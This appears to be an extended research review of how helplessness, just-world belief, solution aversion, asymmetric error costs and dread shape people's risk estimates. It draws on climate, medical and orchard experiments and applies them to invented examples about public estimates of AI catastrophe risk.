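Feinberg and Willer's explanation starts from the belief that the world is fair. People who hold this belief find it hard to accept that global warming will harm those who did little to cause it, above all children. A solution eases the conflict because the harm could be prevented. Without one, they have to give up some of their faith in a fair world or some of their belief in global warming, and Feinberg and Willer think many doubt global warming. This differs from the denial Witte describes, which is a way to control fear. On Feinberg and Willer's account, someone who feels helpless but never expected the world to be fair has no special reason to deny the danger.

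Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes a test of this explanation on 45 volunteers recruited through Craigslist. Half the volunteers unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which were meant to temporarily strengthen their belief in a just world. The other half unscrambled sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Both groups then watched two short films by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. In one, a train sped towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitated a ticking clock as they described the devastation to come. Afterwards, the group given the just-world sentences was 29% more sceptical about climate change than the other group and 21% less willing to reduce its carbon footprint.

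The 29% is a relative difference in average scepticism, so both groups could still have thought the evidence fairly solid. The volunteers rated questions such as "How solid is the evidence that the earth is warming?" from 1 (very solid) to 6 (not at all solid). If one group averaged 2.0 and the other 2.6, the second would be 30% more sceptical, but both averages would still be near the "very solid" end. Everyone watched the same films, so this experiment varied belief in a just world but not the solution. Only the first experiment provides evidence on whether a missing solution makes people doubt a problem.

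Its outcome measure has an advantage over an overall estimate of catastrophe. Whether the earth is warming doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop it, so news about solutions shouldn't change a consistent reader's answer, whereas good news about a solution should lower their overall estimate of catastrophe.

Still, the students may have had other reasons to change their answers. The two endings differed in more than the solution, since one described an apocalypse and the other described new technology. A student who thought the apocalyptic ending was overblown might reasonably have trusted the rest of the article less, including its opening data. The students who read about solutions also became more confident that science could solve the problem, and people who think better of scientists may believe more of what scientists tell them.

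The dire article also may not have convinced readers that warming was unstoppable. Like readers of the fear appeals that didn't mention efficacy, they could have relied on what they already knew about solar panels or carbon taxes. A more precise experiment would give everyone the same apocalyptic passage, then tell half of them that engineers know how to prevent the disaster and the other half that engineers don't.

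### Replication

Both experiments were small. With 97 people in two groups, an effect has to be about 0.6 standard deviations or larger for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 45 people, it has to be about 0.85. Statistically significant results from small experiments also tend to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates don't reach significance.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this worry. They and two co-authors proposed several new experiments, with 6,860 participants in total, in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the original studies were underpowered and that public opinion on climate change had since shifted, so the results needed reassessing. Because the paper is a plan for a test, it doesn't change the evidence for the effect.

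It also describes the original result more narrowly than the press release did. The press release reported shifts among the students in general, with a stronger rise in scepticism among those who believed in a just world. Willer and colleagues wrote that only people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical after a dire message without a solution and less sceptical after one with a solution. On this narrower reading, the experiment provides no evidence for a helplessness discount among everyone else.

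Two of the four people behind that plan, Jan Voelkel and Adina Abeles, also worked on a much larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found only limited evidence that the strategies persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans in a *registered report*, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before the researchers collect the data, so a disappointing result can't keep the study from being published.

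Six of the ten messages changed more than one of the preregistered attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. No message increased donations to environmental causes. The most effective messages also changed several of the beliefs and feelings that might explain their effect, so Voelkel and colleagues could draw only limited conclusions about why they worked. The same problem could arise with a message about solutions. If it made people feel more capable, less afraid and more trusting of scientists, an increase in belief would not show that relief from helplessness was the cause.

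These overall results combine several strategies, so they don't settle whether the solvable message works, but they do suggest what size of effect to expect. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. A change of 4 points, the largest in the megastudy, would then be 0.16 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 600 people per group to detect it reliably. Feinberg and Willer's first experiment had about 48 per group. It seems more likely that much of the difference they saw was chance than that their message was several times as powerful as the best of the ten. A small real effect is still possible.

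### Solutions people dislike

People can also have a motive to doubt a problem that has a good solution. Campbell and Kay (2014) proposed in *Solution Aversion* that some people deny a problem because they dislike what others want to do about it. They tested this in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the experiment on climate change. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then evaluated a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others evaluated a free-market policy, such as one relying on innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 55% of those given the free-market policy said they believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 22% of those given regulation.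 Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

Because the question was about future temperatures, the policy could legitimately have changed people's answers. A Republican who thinks green technology works and carbon taxes don't should expect less warming after reading about green technology, because the world now seems more likely to prevent some of it. Instead, more Republicans accepted the forecast.

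Republicans may also have taken the carbon tax as a sign that the forecast's writer was a political opponent who wanted more regulation, and may have suspected the writer of exaggerating the warming to get it. Whether that distrust was biased depends on how often such writers really exaggerate. Kay's own interpretation is that the more a solution threatens people, the more likely they are to deny the problem.

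The study on crime is evidence that this is not peculiar to conservatives. People read about violent home break-ins and a proposal to either loosen or tighten gun laws. Those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of break-ins when the proposal was to loosen the laws, even though the proposal gave no information about how common break-ins were.

Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and only some of those in the climate experiment were Republicans. If each group had, for illustration, 25 Republicans, the gap of 33 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way, so the real gap could be under 10 points or over 50. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples would give a clearer picture.

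Two later results suggest that the effect on climate opinion is smaller than Campbell and Kay's figures imply, though neither repeats their experiment. Voelkel and colleagues found that their messages worked about equally well on both parties, which counts against theories that expect a message to work best on the group it was designed for. *Solution Aversion* is one such theory, since it implies that a free-market solution should persuade Republicans in particular. The other result concerns an earlier finding that people who strongly defend the existing social system became more supportive of environmental action when they heard that it was patriotic and would protect the American way of life. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports an attempt to replicate that finding.

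### "No solution" and "a solution I dislike"

All participants in the climate experiment read about a policy, and none were told that nothing could be done, so the result isn't evidence of a helplessness discount. Solution aversion depends on the solution seeming possible, because people have no reason to fear a carbon tax they think could never happen.

Some people reject warnings about AI because the warnings seem to imply a halt to development or heavy regulation. Suppose Nadia runs a software company that depends on ever better AI models. She thinks governments could stop AI development and fears they will. If this makes her doubt that AI is dangerous, she is showing solution aversion. Campaigners such as PauseAI present the warning along with the demand for a halt, so Nadia usually hears both together. Tom, who thinks nobody can control AI, might play down the same danger because he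 feels helpless.

A convincing report that governments could enforce an international halt on the most advanced AI would not change a consistent person's estimate of the risk from unrestricted development. If Tom had been discounting the danger because it seemed unstoppable, his estimate should rise after he reads the report. Nadia's should fall, because the remedy she dreads would have become more realistic. The table shows the direction of each person's change for this report and for one with the opposite message.

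| What the report concludes | Consistent person | Helplessness discount (Tom) | Solution aversion (Nadia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments could enforce a halt | No change | Rises | Falls |
| Governments could not enforce a halt | No change | Falls | Rises |

If an experiment mixed people like Tom with people like Nadia, their changes could cancel out, and the researchers might conclude that neither bias existed. They could avoid this by asking beforehand how much each participant would welcome a halt.

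People often say "we can't just stop AI". Some mean that nobody has the power to stop it, and others mean that stopping it would require giving up too much. A survey with only one question, whether anything can be done about AI, would have trouble telling these groups apart, because someone in the second group might tick "nothing can be done" and be counted as feeling helpless. Asking separately whether a measure would work and whether the respondent would support it avoids this problem.

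Some people hold both views at once. They may believe that voluntary safety standards are useless and that only a worldwide halt would work, but find a halt intolerable. A report that some milder measure would work should make them feel both less helpless and less threatened. If their estimate of the risk from unrestricted development then rose, the researchers could infer that one of the two biases had lowered it, but not which one.

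### Illnesses without a treatment

In medicine, a researcher can vary whether a condition is treatable without bringing in politics. Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning, whose work Pharmaceutical Business Review summarised, found that people tend to seek a diagnostic test for a condition they see as severe if they think it is treatable, and to avoid the test if they think it is not. HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006) quotes Dawson as saying that people who think they have no control may "go out of their way to actively avoid any information".

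A person who avoids a test may think she quite likely has the illness, so avoidance is not necessarily denial. If she felt certain she was healthy, she would have little reason to fear the result.

Avoiding the test can even be the sensible choice. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 10% chance of having some disease. Treatment, if it existed, would be worth 100 points to her, and the trouble and dread of being tested would cost her 4. If the disease is treatable, the test is worth

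0.10 × 100 − 4 = 6 points,

so she should take it. If it isn't treatable, and knowing would not help her plan her life, the test is worth

0.10 × 0 − 4 = −4 points,

so she should decline. Her estimate of the risk is 10% in both cases. As with the smokers, researchers who observed only her choice could mistake a change in tractability for a change in perceived probability.

A later set of experiments suggests that avoidance is not purely reflexive. Medical Xpress' *Contemplation increases willingness to follow up with the doctor* (2013) reports that people became more likely to seek information about their own health risks after thinking about why they might or might not want to know. In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants that a made-up condition, TAA deficiency, was treatable and others that it wasn't. Reflection made people more willing to get their test results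 only if they thought the condition was treatable. If people had avoided results for the untreatable condition out of unthinking panic, reflection might have helped there too, so perhaps they thought about it and still saw nothing to gain.

The avoidance experiments end before participants receive any bad news, so they can't test whether people disbelieve it. To test that, an experiment could tell all participants that they had tested positive for the same invented condition, tell half of them that a treatment existed, and then ask everyone how likely the result was to be correct. Lower answers from those who weren't told of a treatment would mean that they were discounting the evidence.

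Avoidance could still keep an estimate too low in the long run. Suppose two people start with a 5% estimate of some danger, and each would raise it to 20% after reading the available evidence. One reads it, but the other sees no point in upsetting herself and doesn't, so her estimate stays at 5%. Asking for her estimate before and after a message about helplessness would show no change, yet it is lower than it would be if she thought somebody could do something about the danger. Most people can easily go without reading about AI, so avoidance seems at least as plausible an explanation for low estimates of its risk as outright denial.

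### Leaving a complicated problem to the authorities

People may also avoid learning about a problem because they feel unable to understand it. *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (Shepherd and Kay, 2012) proposed that when an issue seems too complicated, people feel dependent on the government to deal with it, and they come to trust the government more because depending on somebody incompetent is uncomfortable. They would then avoid information that might damage that trust, and so go on not understanding the issue.

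In Shepherd and Kay's first study, 48 Canadian undergraduates read about two experimental energy technologies, half in plain language and half in jargon. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how much they trusted the agencies in charge of Canada's energy to manage each technology. The average rating was 6.31 among those who read the jargon and 5.39 among those who read the plain version. Shepherd and Kay point out that a more complicated technology should, if anything, make people less sure that anyone can manage it.

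This may have been a sensible response, because the students heard that the agencies included scientists, and someone who can't follow a technical text can reasonably assume that scientists can. The second study, in which 46 students read about a plant-based fuel, makes that explanation less convincing. It also asked whether politicians should have the final say on energy, and average support was 3.37 after the simple description and 4.17 after the complicated one. Both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so the students were still somewhat opposed to leaving the decision to politicians. Those who had read the complicated version also thought that pictures of dependence better represented the public's relationship with the government, and this feeling of dependence statistically accounted for part of the increase in trust.

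In the third study, Shepherd and Kay asked 163 Americans how complicated they found managing energy resources. They then told some that the country had 240 years of recoverable oil left and others that it had 40. To measure avoidance, they had participants rate statements such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is". People who found the subject more complicated were clearly more inclined to avoid it if they had heard 40 years, but there was no reliable relationship among those who had heard 240. Avoidance therefore seemed to depend on how urgent the problem was, which suggests that people were protecting themselves and had not simply lost interest.

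The evidence for this chain is fairly weak. The first two studies had tiny samples, and several of the main results, including the effect of urgency, only just reached statistical significance. This is a common warning sign in psychology, because researchers can often find a way to make a borderline result significant. Shepherd and Kay also measured trust and avoidance in these studies, but didn't ask participants how likely an oil shortage was.

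Even so, their account suggests another way in which people who feel powerless could end up with a low estimate of AI risk. These people have low self-efficacy but high confidence in the government, which is a form of collective efficacy, so they aren't helpless in the full sense. In the invented AI example, suppose a person begins with an even chance that governments take effective action and puts the overall risk at 17.5%. Then she reads a technical article about AI, understands little of it and decides that the experts must have it in hand. If her probability of effective action goes up to 0.8, her overall estimate becomes

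P(C) = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10.

Her arithmetic is sound. If she made a mistake, it was trusting the government more because she understood less. Her estimate for unrestricted development is still 30%, but it would have fallen if feeling helpless had led her to discount the risk.

Tom's remark that somebody would be stopping AI if it were dangerous may come partly from this kind of trust, which would explain why he is so sure that governments would have noticed the danger and acted. Reading that governments had no plan for advanced AI should weaken his trust and raise his estimate of the risk, but he is unlikely to read that if Shepherd and Kay are right.

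## How control over an outcome changes probability judgements

Research on judgement has found that a person's sense of control can shift their estimates even when they aren't in denial, but not always in the same direction. In one set of experiments, people judged a terrible outcome more likely when somebody could still prevent it, which implies that helplessness should lower estimates. But research on personal risk and on dread suggests that helplessness raises them.

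### The poisoned orchard

In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) showed participants in online experiments a grid of more than 2,000 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees had good fruit and yellow trees had bad fruit. Fewer than 5% of the cells were yellow in one grid, half in another, and more than 90% in a third. Participants used the grid to estimate the chance that a farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random. Some read that the bad apples were sour, and the others that they were fatally poisonous.

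People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous, even though everyone saw the same grids and so the right answer was the same. The gap was small, at about 5 percentage points in the first experiment and about 3 in each of two repeats, calculated from the statistics in a doctoral thesis by Harris (2009), *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*.

Harris then tried a different story, in which a bomber running out of fuel has to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. If the bomb lands in the river it does no harm, and if it lands on the ground it explodes. For some participants the ground was a crowded city whose inhabitants would all die, and for others it was empty fields. This time, in two experiments with 61 and 110 people left after exclusions, the estimates for the city and the fields did not reliably differ. Both experiments are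 in the thesis but not in the published paper.

Control might explain the difference. The farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, but nobody could stop the bomb from falling. To test this, Harris and colleagues told 192 people about the poisonous apples. Some read that the farmer was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt his daughter, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Others read that he had tried everything and had no feasible steps left. Estimates averaged about 3 points higher in the group helping him decide, although the two groups' estimates agreed for the grid with the most poisoned trees.

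A last experiment, on 205 people, varied both control and severity. Debris from air force training flights might fall on a town, killing anyone beneath it, or on wasteland. People gave significantly higher probability estimates for the town than for the wasteland if the air force was still considering the site and had asked for their estimate, but not if it had nowhere else to train. The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence that control mattered. The stories also changed two things at once, because participants who read that the air force could still act also read that their estimate would inform the decision.

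These experiments also offer a limited test of denial. If people avoid believing in disasters that nobody can prevent, they should have given a lower estimate for the city than for the empty fields, but they didn't. Estimates for the story in which the farmer could do nothing were also no lower than those other participants gave for sour apples. However, the bomb was imaginary, so participants had no need to protect themselves from the thought of it, and they could see the probability, which left little room for wishful thinking. People might still deny a real danger whose probability nobody can look up.

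The estimates were lower when the farmer could do nothing, which is evidence against an explanation Harris considered, that the poison had frightened people into overestimating the danger. Fear usually goes with a lack of control, so it should have made those estimates the highest.

### Why the cost of an error matters

Harris and colleagues' own explanation is an *asymmetric loss function*, which means that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. The farmer's daughter may die if he underestimates the danger, while overestimating it only leads him to put up a fence he didn't need, so it makes sense for him to lean towards a high estimate. If he can do nothing about the danger, no decision depends on his estimate, and he gains nothing by leaning either way.

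Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, proposed that people allow for which error would be worse in many judgements. In an experiment she describes, people who thought themselves equally prone to skin cancer and stomach trouble took "a slight chance" to mean a higher number when it referred to cancer. Underestimating the risk of cancer is the worse error because it may mean missing a fatal illness rather than having a few unnecessary check-ups.

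Economists and statisticians have worked out the best forecast in such cases, which Christoffersen and Diebold (1994), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, describe as arising routinely in many fields. Suppose a person must report a single figure, r, for a probability they are unsure of. Each unit by which the report is too low costs a, and each unit by which it is too high costs b. Let F(r) be the chance, in the person's own opinion, that the true figure lies below r. If they raise the report slightly, they lose b for each unit if it was already too high, which has probability F(r), and save a for each unit if it was too low, which has probability 1 − F(r). They should keep raising it until the two balance:

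b × F(r) = a × [1 − F(r)], which gives F(r) = a / (a + b).

The best report is therefore the a/(a + b) *quantile* of the person's uncertainty, the value they think the truth falls below with probability a/(a + b). If the two errors are equally bad, this is the median.

Imagine Helen, who advises a government on AI. She thinks that the risk of catastrophe from unrestricted development could be anything from 0 to 40%, with every value in that range equally plausible. The government could still act, and she thinks that understating the risk would be three times as costly as overstating it, so a = 3 and b = 1. Her best report is the 0.75 quantile:

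0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30.

Reporting the midpoint, 20%, would be a worse choice. Its expected cost is 0.20, against 0.15 for a report of 30%.

Helen then learns that the government can do nothing about AI. Her figure no longer affects anyone's safety, and all that remains is an ordinary wish to be accurate, which treats the two errors alike. With a = b, her best report is the median:

0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20.

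Her estimate for unrestricted development has fallen by a third, although the only news was about the remedy. Her belief about the risk hasn't changed, because she still thinks it could be anything from 0 to 40%. Her earlier estimate was exaggerated, which was useful while somebody could act on it, and helplessness has removed the exaggeration without adding a bias. Under the consistency test set out earlier, the fall would wrongly count as a helplessness discount.

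Weber points out that the theory predicts no effect if overestimating and underestimating the risk are equally bad, and the opposite effect if overestimating is worse. An AI researcher might, for example, worry more about seeming alarmist, or about provoking needless restrictions, than about saying too little. If he shares Helen's uncertainty but weighs the two errors in the reverse proportion, he reports the 0.25 quantile, which is 10%. Learning that nothing can be done would raise his figure to 20%.

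Estimates also shift more when people are less certain. If underestimating is three times as bad as overestimating, and all values in a range are equally plausible, the reported estimate will be above the midpoint by a quarter of the range's width. A shift of 3 points, as in the orchard example, would correspond to a range about 12 points wide. People are far less sure about AI than about the share of yellow cells in a grid, so the same habit could shift their estimates of AI risk further. But a member of the public answering an anonymous survey has little reason to think that any decision depends on their answer. They may not have exaggerated the risk in the first place, in which case there would be no exaggeration for helplessness to reduce.

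It's also unclear whether people like Helen know they are leaning. The formula applies even if she changes only what she reports. Harris suspects that the lean also affects what people sincerely believe, and cites a bargaining experiment by William Bottom and Paul Paese. Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit, and the guesses erred in the profitable direction. When the real limits were revealed at the end, some participants stuck to their guesses and concluded that their opponents were lying.

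If Helen sincerely believes her 30% estimate for as long as the government can act, asking for her range may not reveal her upward bias, because the range may have moved up too. A better experiment would keep control the same for all participants and tell only half of them that a decision-maker would use their figures. Other explanations also need to be ruled out. One is that people mistake the agitation a bad outcome causes for a sense that it is likely, which De Moliere (2015) set out to test in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*.

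### Feeling in control of one's own risk

People tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others, which psychologists call the *optimistic bias*. Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and found that the bias was stronger in people who felt more in control. An earlier version of their analysis, with 21 studies, found a correlation of 0.49 between perceived control and the bias. The strength of the relationship varied with participants' nationality, whether they were students, how much at risk they were, and how the researchers measured the bias.

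A strong optimistic bias can come from a low estimate of one's own risk or a high estimate of other people's, and only the first would be very informative about helplessness. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, looked for studies that recorded the two estimates separately. In three samples asked about HIV, people who felt more in control rated their own risk lower, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.28. Among 84 Dutch high school students asked about dangers such as cancer and drinking problems, the correlation was −0.33. Perceived control was less consistently related to estimates of other people's risk, and some samples showed no reliable relationship.

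People who feel less in control generally give higher estimates of their own risk, which is the opposite of a helplessness discount. They may well be right to do so, because someone who can take precautions and intends to is safer. This effect of precautions is the rescue term in the formula for P(C), applied to one person.

The correlations are modest, though, and researchers measured perceived control without changing it. People whose circumstances expose them to HIV may report both little control and high risk because both are true.

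Researchers dispute whether the optimistic bias exists. Harris argues that it may be a statistical artefact, and found no evidence of a real bias in two studies. In a hypothetical example of how a questionnaire could create this artefact, ten people rate their risk of a disease from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely). One has a 50% risk and the other nine have a 1% risk each, so the average is 5.9%. The nine answer −2 and the tenth answers +3, the maximum. The group's mean is −1.5, which looks like optimism, although everyone correctly placed themselves above or below the average. The correlations with people's own estimates are less open to this objection because they don't depend on a comparison.

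Helplessness also tends to lower people's mood, which can raise their estimates too. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe three papers in which students with more symptoms of depression rated bad events as more likely to happen to them. Lauren Alloy and Anthony Ahrens, who wrote one of the papers, thought this was because depressed people believe they can't get the outcomes they want. Other researchers thought that low mood brings bad memories to mind, and found that the difference vanished when depressed students turned their attention away from themselves. This result favours the memory explanation, because turning attention outward would not obviously stop helplessness from affecting estimates.

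In an experiment, Andrea Abele and Petra Hermer induced students' moods and asked them to estimate probabilities from 0 to 100. Students in a sad mood put their own risk of various bad events at 33 on average, compared with 23 for students in a neutral mood. Their estimates for the average student were 30 and 27, which was not a reliable difference. If hopelessness about AI makes people sad, this is evidence that it could raise their estimates. But the risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone may be more like the average student's risk, for which the difference was small, than like one's own.

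People may also brace for bad news by raising their estimates of how likely it is. Kevin Taylor and James Shepperd led students to believe they were being tested for TAA deficiency, the made-up condition also used in the avoidance experiments. Most thought they were less likely than the average student to have it. But those who believed it was serious and were told to expect their results within moments rated their own risk as no lower than average. Their estimates rose even though they could not change the result, apparently because they were anxious and wanted to avoid a nasty surprise. No such result is imminent for AI, so people have less reason to brace for one.

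### Dread

A third body of research concerns why some hazards alarm people more than others that kill more often. Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on qualities such as how new, fatal and controllable they were. The ratings fell into two broad groups. Slovic called one of them *dread risk*, as in his *Perception of risk* (1987). It combined a lack of control with catastrophic and fatal consequences, a gut feeling of dread, and an uneven spread of risks and benefits.

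Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 83 Americans recruited online, excluding eight who hadn't read the instructions. Participants ranked the 30 activities and technologies in much the same order of riskiness as people had in 1978. Dread influenced these judgements more than it had in 1978, and a lack of control contributed more to dread.

This suggests that people who think AI is uncontrollable will see it as riskier, but the evidence comes from comparing different hazards. Nuclear power and swimming differ in controllability and in nearly everything else. Dread also combines several qualities, so its influence can't be attributed to control alone. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to describe the same hazard as controllable to some people and uncontrollable to others, as Harris and colleagues did with the orchard.

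Ratings of riskiness are also a poor guide to probability. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked people to consider the risk of dying from each item, give the least risky one a 10, and score the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. A participant might know this and still give nuclear power the higher score, because a reactor accident could be much worse than a crash.

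Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that when a fearsome risk stirs strong emotions, people neglect its probability and so exaggerate the benefits of measures against it. Someone reacting this way could call AI terrifying without having a view on whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%.

### Why the same loss of control can push estimates both ways

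The results on the orchard and on personal risk seem to conflict because the participants were answering different questions. The orchard participants judged the chance that an apple would be poisonous if the daughter picked one at random. A fence would keep her from picking, but it would not change how many trees were poisoned. Their answers correspond to P(C|not A), the risk if nobody acts. People who estimate their own chance of catching HIV are giving something closer to P(C), because they allow for the precautions they expect to take.

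Helen could show both effects at once. While the government can act, she reports a 30% risk from unrestricted development. If she also thinks there is an 80% chance that it will act, and that this would cut the risk to 5%, her overall estimate is 10% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5%). When she learns that nothing can be done, her figure for unrestricted development falls to 20%, but her overall estimate rises to 20% because she no longer expects the government to reduce the risk. Helplessness would therefore appear to make people complacent if a survey asked only about unrestricted development, and to make them despair if it asked only for the overall estimate.

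It also matters who has control. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants whether "you, by personal skill or diligence," could avoid death or serious injury. An airline passenger has almost no control by that standard, yet participants gave commercial aviation a 34, well below the 50 for motor vehicles. They may have thought that the pilots were in control, or known that flying is safe. In the orchard experiments, the farmer had control and the participants could only advise him.

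Most people have little control over AI, like passengers on a plane, so their risk estimates should depend on how much they trust the companies and governments in charge, and hardly at all on their own abilities. AI developers are more like drivers of a car, and may give low estimates because they are confident in their own skill, whether or not that confidence is justified.

None of the research on personal risk settles how people judge a danger that everyone shares, because the optimistic bias is a belief that one is safer than other people. Confidence in one's own side might carry over to shared dangers. A person could think that her country's laboratories will be careful and that only foreign ones are dangerous, then feel less safe on learning that her country's have no more control over their systems than the rest.

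The table shows what each mechanism predicts when people come to believe that nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe. It includes just-world belief and solution aversion for comparison.

| Mechanism | Predicted change | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent reasoning | Overall estimate rises; estimate for unrestricted development stays put | Both estimates, before and after news about the remedy alone |
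| Denial as a way to control fear | Estimate for unrestricted development falls | That estimate and a separate measure of fear, taken before and after the news |
| Just-world belief | The same estimate falls, mainly in people who expect the world to be fair | Belief in a just world, measured beforehand |
| Solution aversion | The same estimate rises in people who dreaded the remedy | How much they would welcome the remedy, asked beforehand |
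| Asymmetric costs | Reported figure for unrestricted development falls if underestimates had been the costlier error, and rises if overestimates had been | Whether the figure changes when people learn that it will inform a decision |
| Loss of personal control | Estimate of one's own risk rises; estimate for a shared catastrophe barely moves | Separate estimates for oneself and for the world, after changing only personal control |
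| Low mood | Estimate of one's own risk rises; effect on shared risks is uncertain | Mood, recorded alongside a numerical estimate |
| Dread | Ratings of riskiness rise; numerical probability may not | A rating and a probability from the same people |

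## Fatalism about climate change and nuclear war

Many people think that nobody will stop climate change or prevent a nuclear war, and some of them still think a catastrophe is very likely. Climate scientists and campaigners worry about *climate doomism*, which *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024) defines as the belief that catastrophic warming is now inevitable and that no action can avert it. A doomer who reasons about the climate as Ruth does about AI might put the chance of catastrophic warming at 95% if governments do nothing and 93% if they act. The doomer's estimates are high and her effort is low, whereas a helplessness discount would make both low.

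Studies of doomers can't show whether helplessness lowers estimates of risk, because researchers count people as doomers only if they see a serious danger. In *Navigating the climate change minefield*, 1,542 American English speakers read a paragraph that compared climate change to a cliff edge or a minefield. The researchers classed a response as doomist if it combined a strong sense of urgency with little belief that the world would address the problem, or that the respondent's own actions could help. A respondent who felt just as helpless but saw no urgency would not have counted.

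### "Too late" and "they won't do enough"

*Navigating the climate change minefield* describes doomism as more common in the United States than climate scepticism. Recent polls don't support this if doomism means thinking it is already too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that 9% of Americans think so. *Climate Change in the American Mind*, from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reports that 13% thought in late 2025 that global warming was not happening.

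People also seem to overestimate how common doomism is. *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, a 2025 survey of 1,431 people by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, found that 11–12% described themselves as doomers, meaning they believed climate action no longer matters. On average, respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians were doomers.

Many more people doubt that governments will act. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that about six in ten Americans think the world's countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025*, only 35% of respondents believed governments will be able to stop the most damaging effects.

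Doomers who say it is "too late" hold a belief about tractability, because they think action would be useless even if it happened. "They won't do enough" is a belief about P(A), the probability that serious action happens, and someone in Pew's majority may still think that cutting emissions would work perfectly well. Either belief should raise a consistent person's overall estimate of the risk.

The weaker belief can also lead people to the stronger one. In Polish interviews described in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, participants grew more hopeless as they learned about failed efforts to stop climate change. Emissions kept rising whatever anyone did, so participants concluded that humanity could not stop the rise, and some expected society to collapse.

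### Fatalists do less, but do they see less danger?

*Unstoppable climate change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) analysed two cross-national surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less likely among people who believed climate change was unstoppable.

Mayer and Smith also found that fatalism "moderates risk perception". In statistics, a moderator changes how strongly two other variables are linked, so this seems to mean that seeing a danger did less to make fatalists act, not that they saw less danger. The outcomes were behaviour and willingness to pay, so these results don't establish whether fatalists gave higher or lower estimates of the risk. "Unstoppable" is also ambiguous, because someone who attributes warming to natural cycles might agree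 that nobody can stop it and still think it harmless.

Experiments are better at separating belief from effort. In *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017) tested whether feeling helpless makes wasting energy seem less wrong. In one experiment, 436 Americans read one of two versions of a short article about climate change. One version described individual action as easy and as having a strong effect on a person's own carbon emissions, while the other described it as difficult and as having almost no effect on global emissions.

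Readers of the discouraging article rated the effectiveness of individual action at 3.37 out of 7, compared with 4.96 among readers of the encouraging one, a difference of 0.90 standard deviations. But the two groups did not reliably differ in their belief in climate change (a gap of 0.10 standard deviations, 95% CI −0.09 to 0.29). The belief scale covered whether the climate is warming and whether this seriously threatens human life. It did not measure a probability, but a person in denial would presumably have scored lower on it.

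Readers of the discouraging article saw saving energy as less of a moral matter and had weaker intentions to do it. This needn't involve self-deception, because if turning up the heating makes no difference to anyone else, it is hard to see why it would be wrong.

A second experiment, with 296 people, added a control group that read nothing about efficacy. Belief in climate change again did not depend on the article, immediately afterwards or about eight days later, when 221 participants answered a second survey. People who had read the more discouraging versions reported saving less energy between the two surveys.

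These are among the most useful climate experiments on this question because Salomon and colleagues checked that the discouraging article made people feel less effective. Feinberg and Willer's dire article, by contrast, may have left readers' views about solutions unchanged. The results don't exclude a small discount, since the confidence interval includes effects as large as those of the best climate messages in the megastudy. They also concern only personal power. One household's inability to affect the climate is almost no evidence of how bad warming will be, so participants whose belief didn't change were being consistent. The article did not reduce support for government policies either, which suggests that readers had not given up on collective action. Someone who came to think that governments were helpless too might react differently.

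Belief in governments may matter more for action than belief in oneself. Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *4 key facts about what motivates climate action* describes research that Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published in June 2026. They found that people's confidence in the government's ability to deal with difficult environmental problems best predicted whether they campaigned, took part in politics, gave money or changed their lifestyles. This makes sense for advocacy at least, since there is little point in lobbying a government that couldn't deliver. But these outcomes are all actions, so the finding doesn't show whether people with less confidence thought severe climate change more or less likely.

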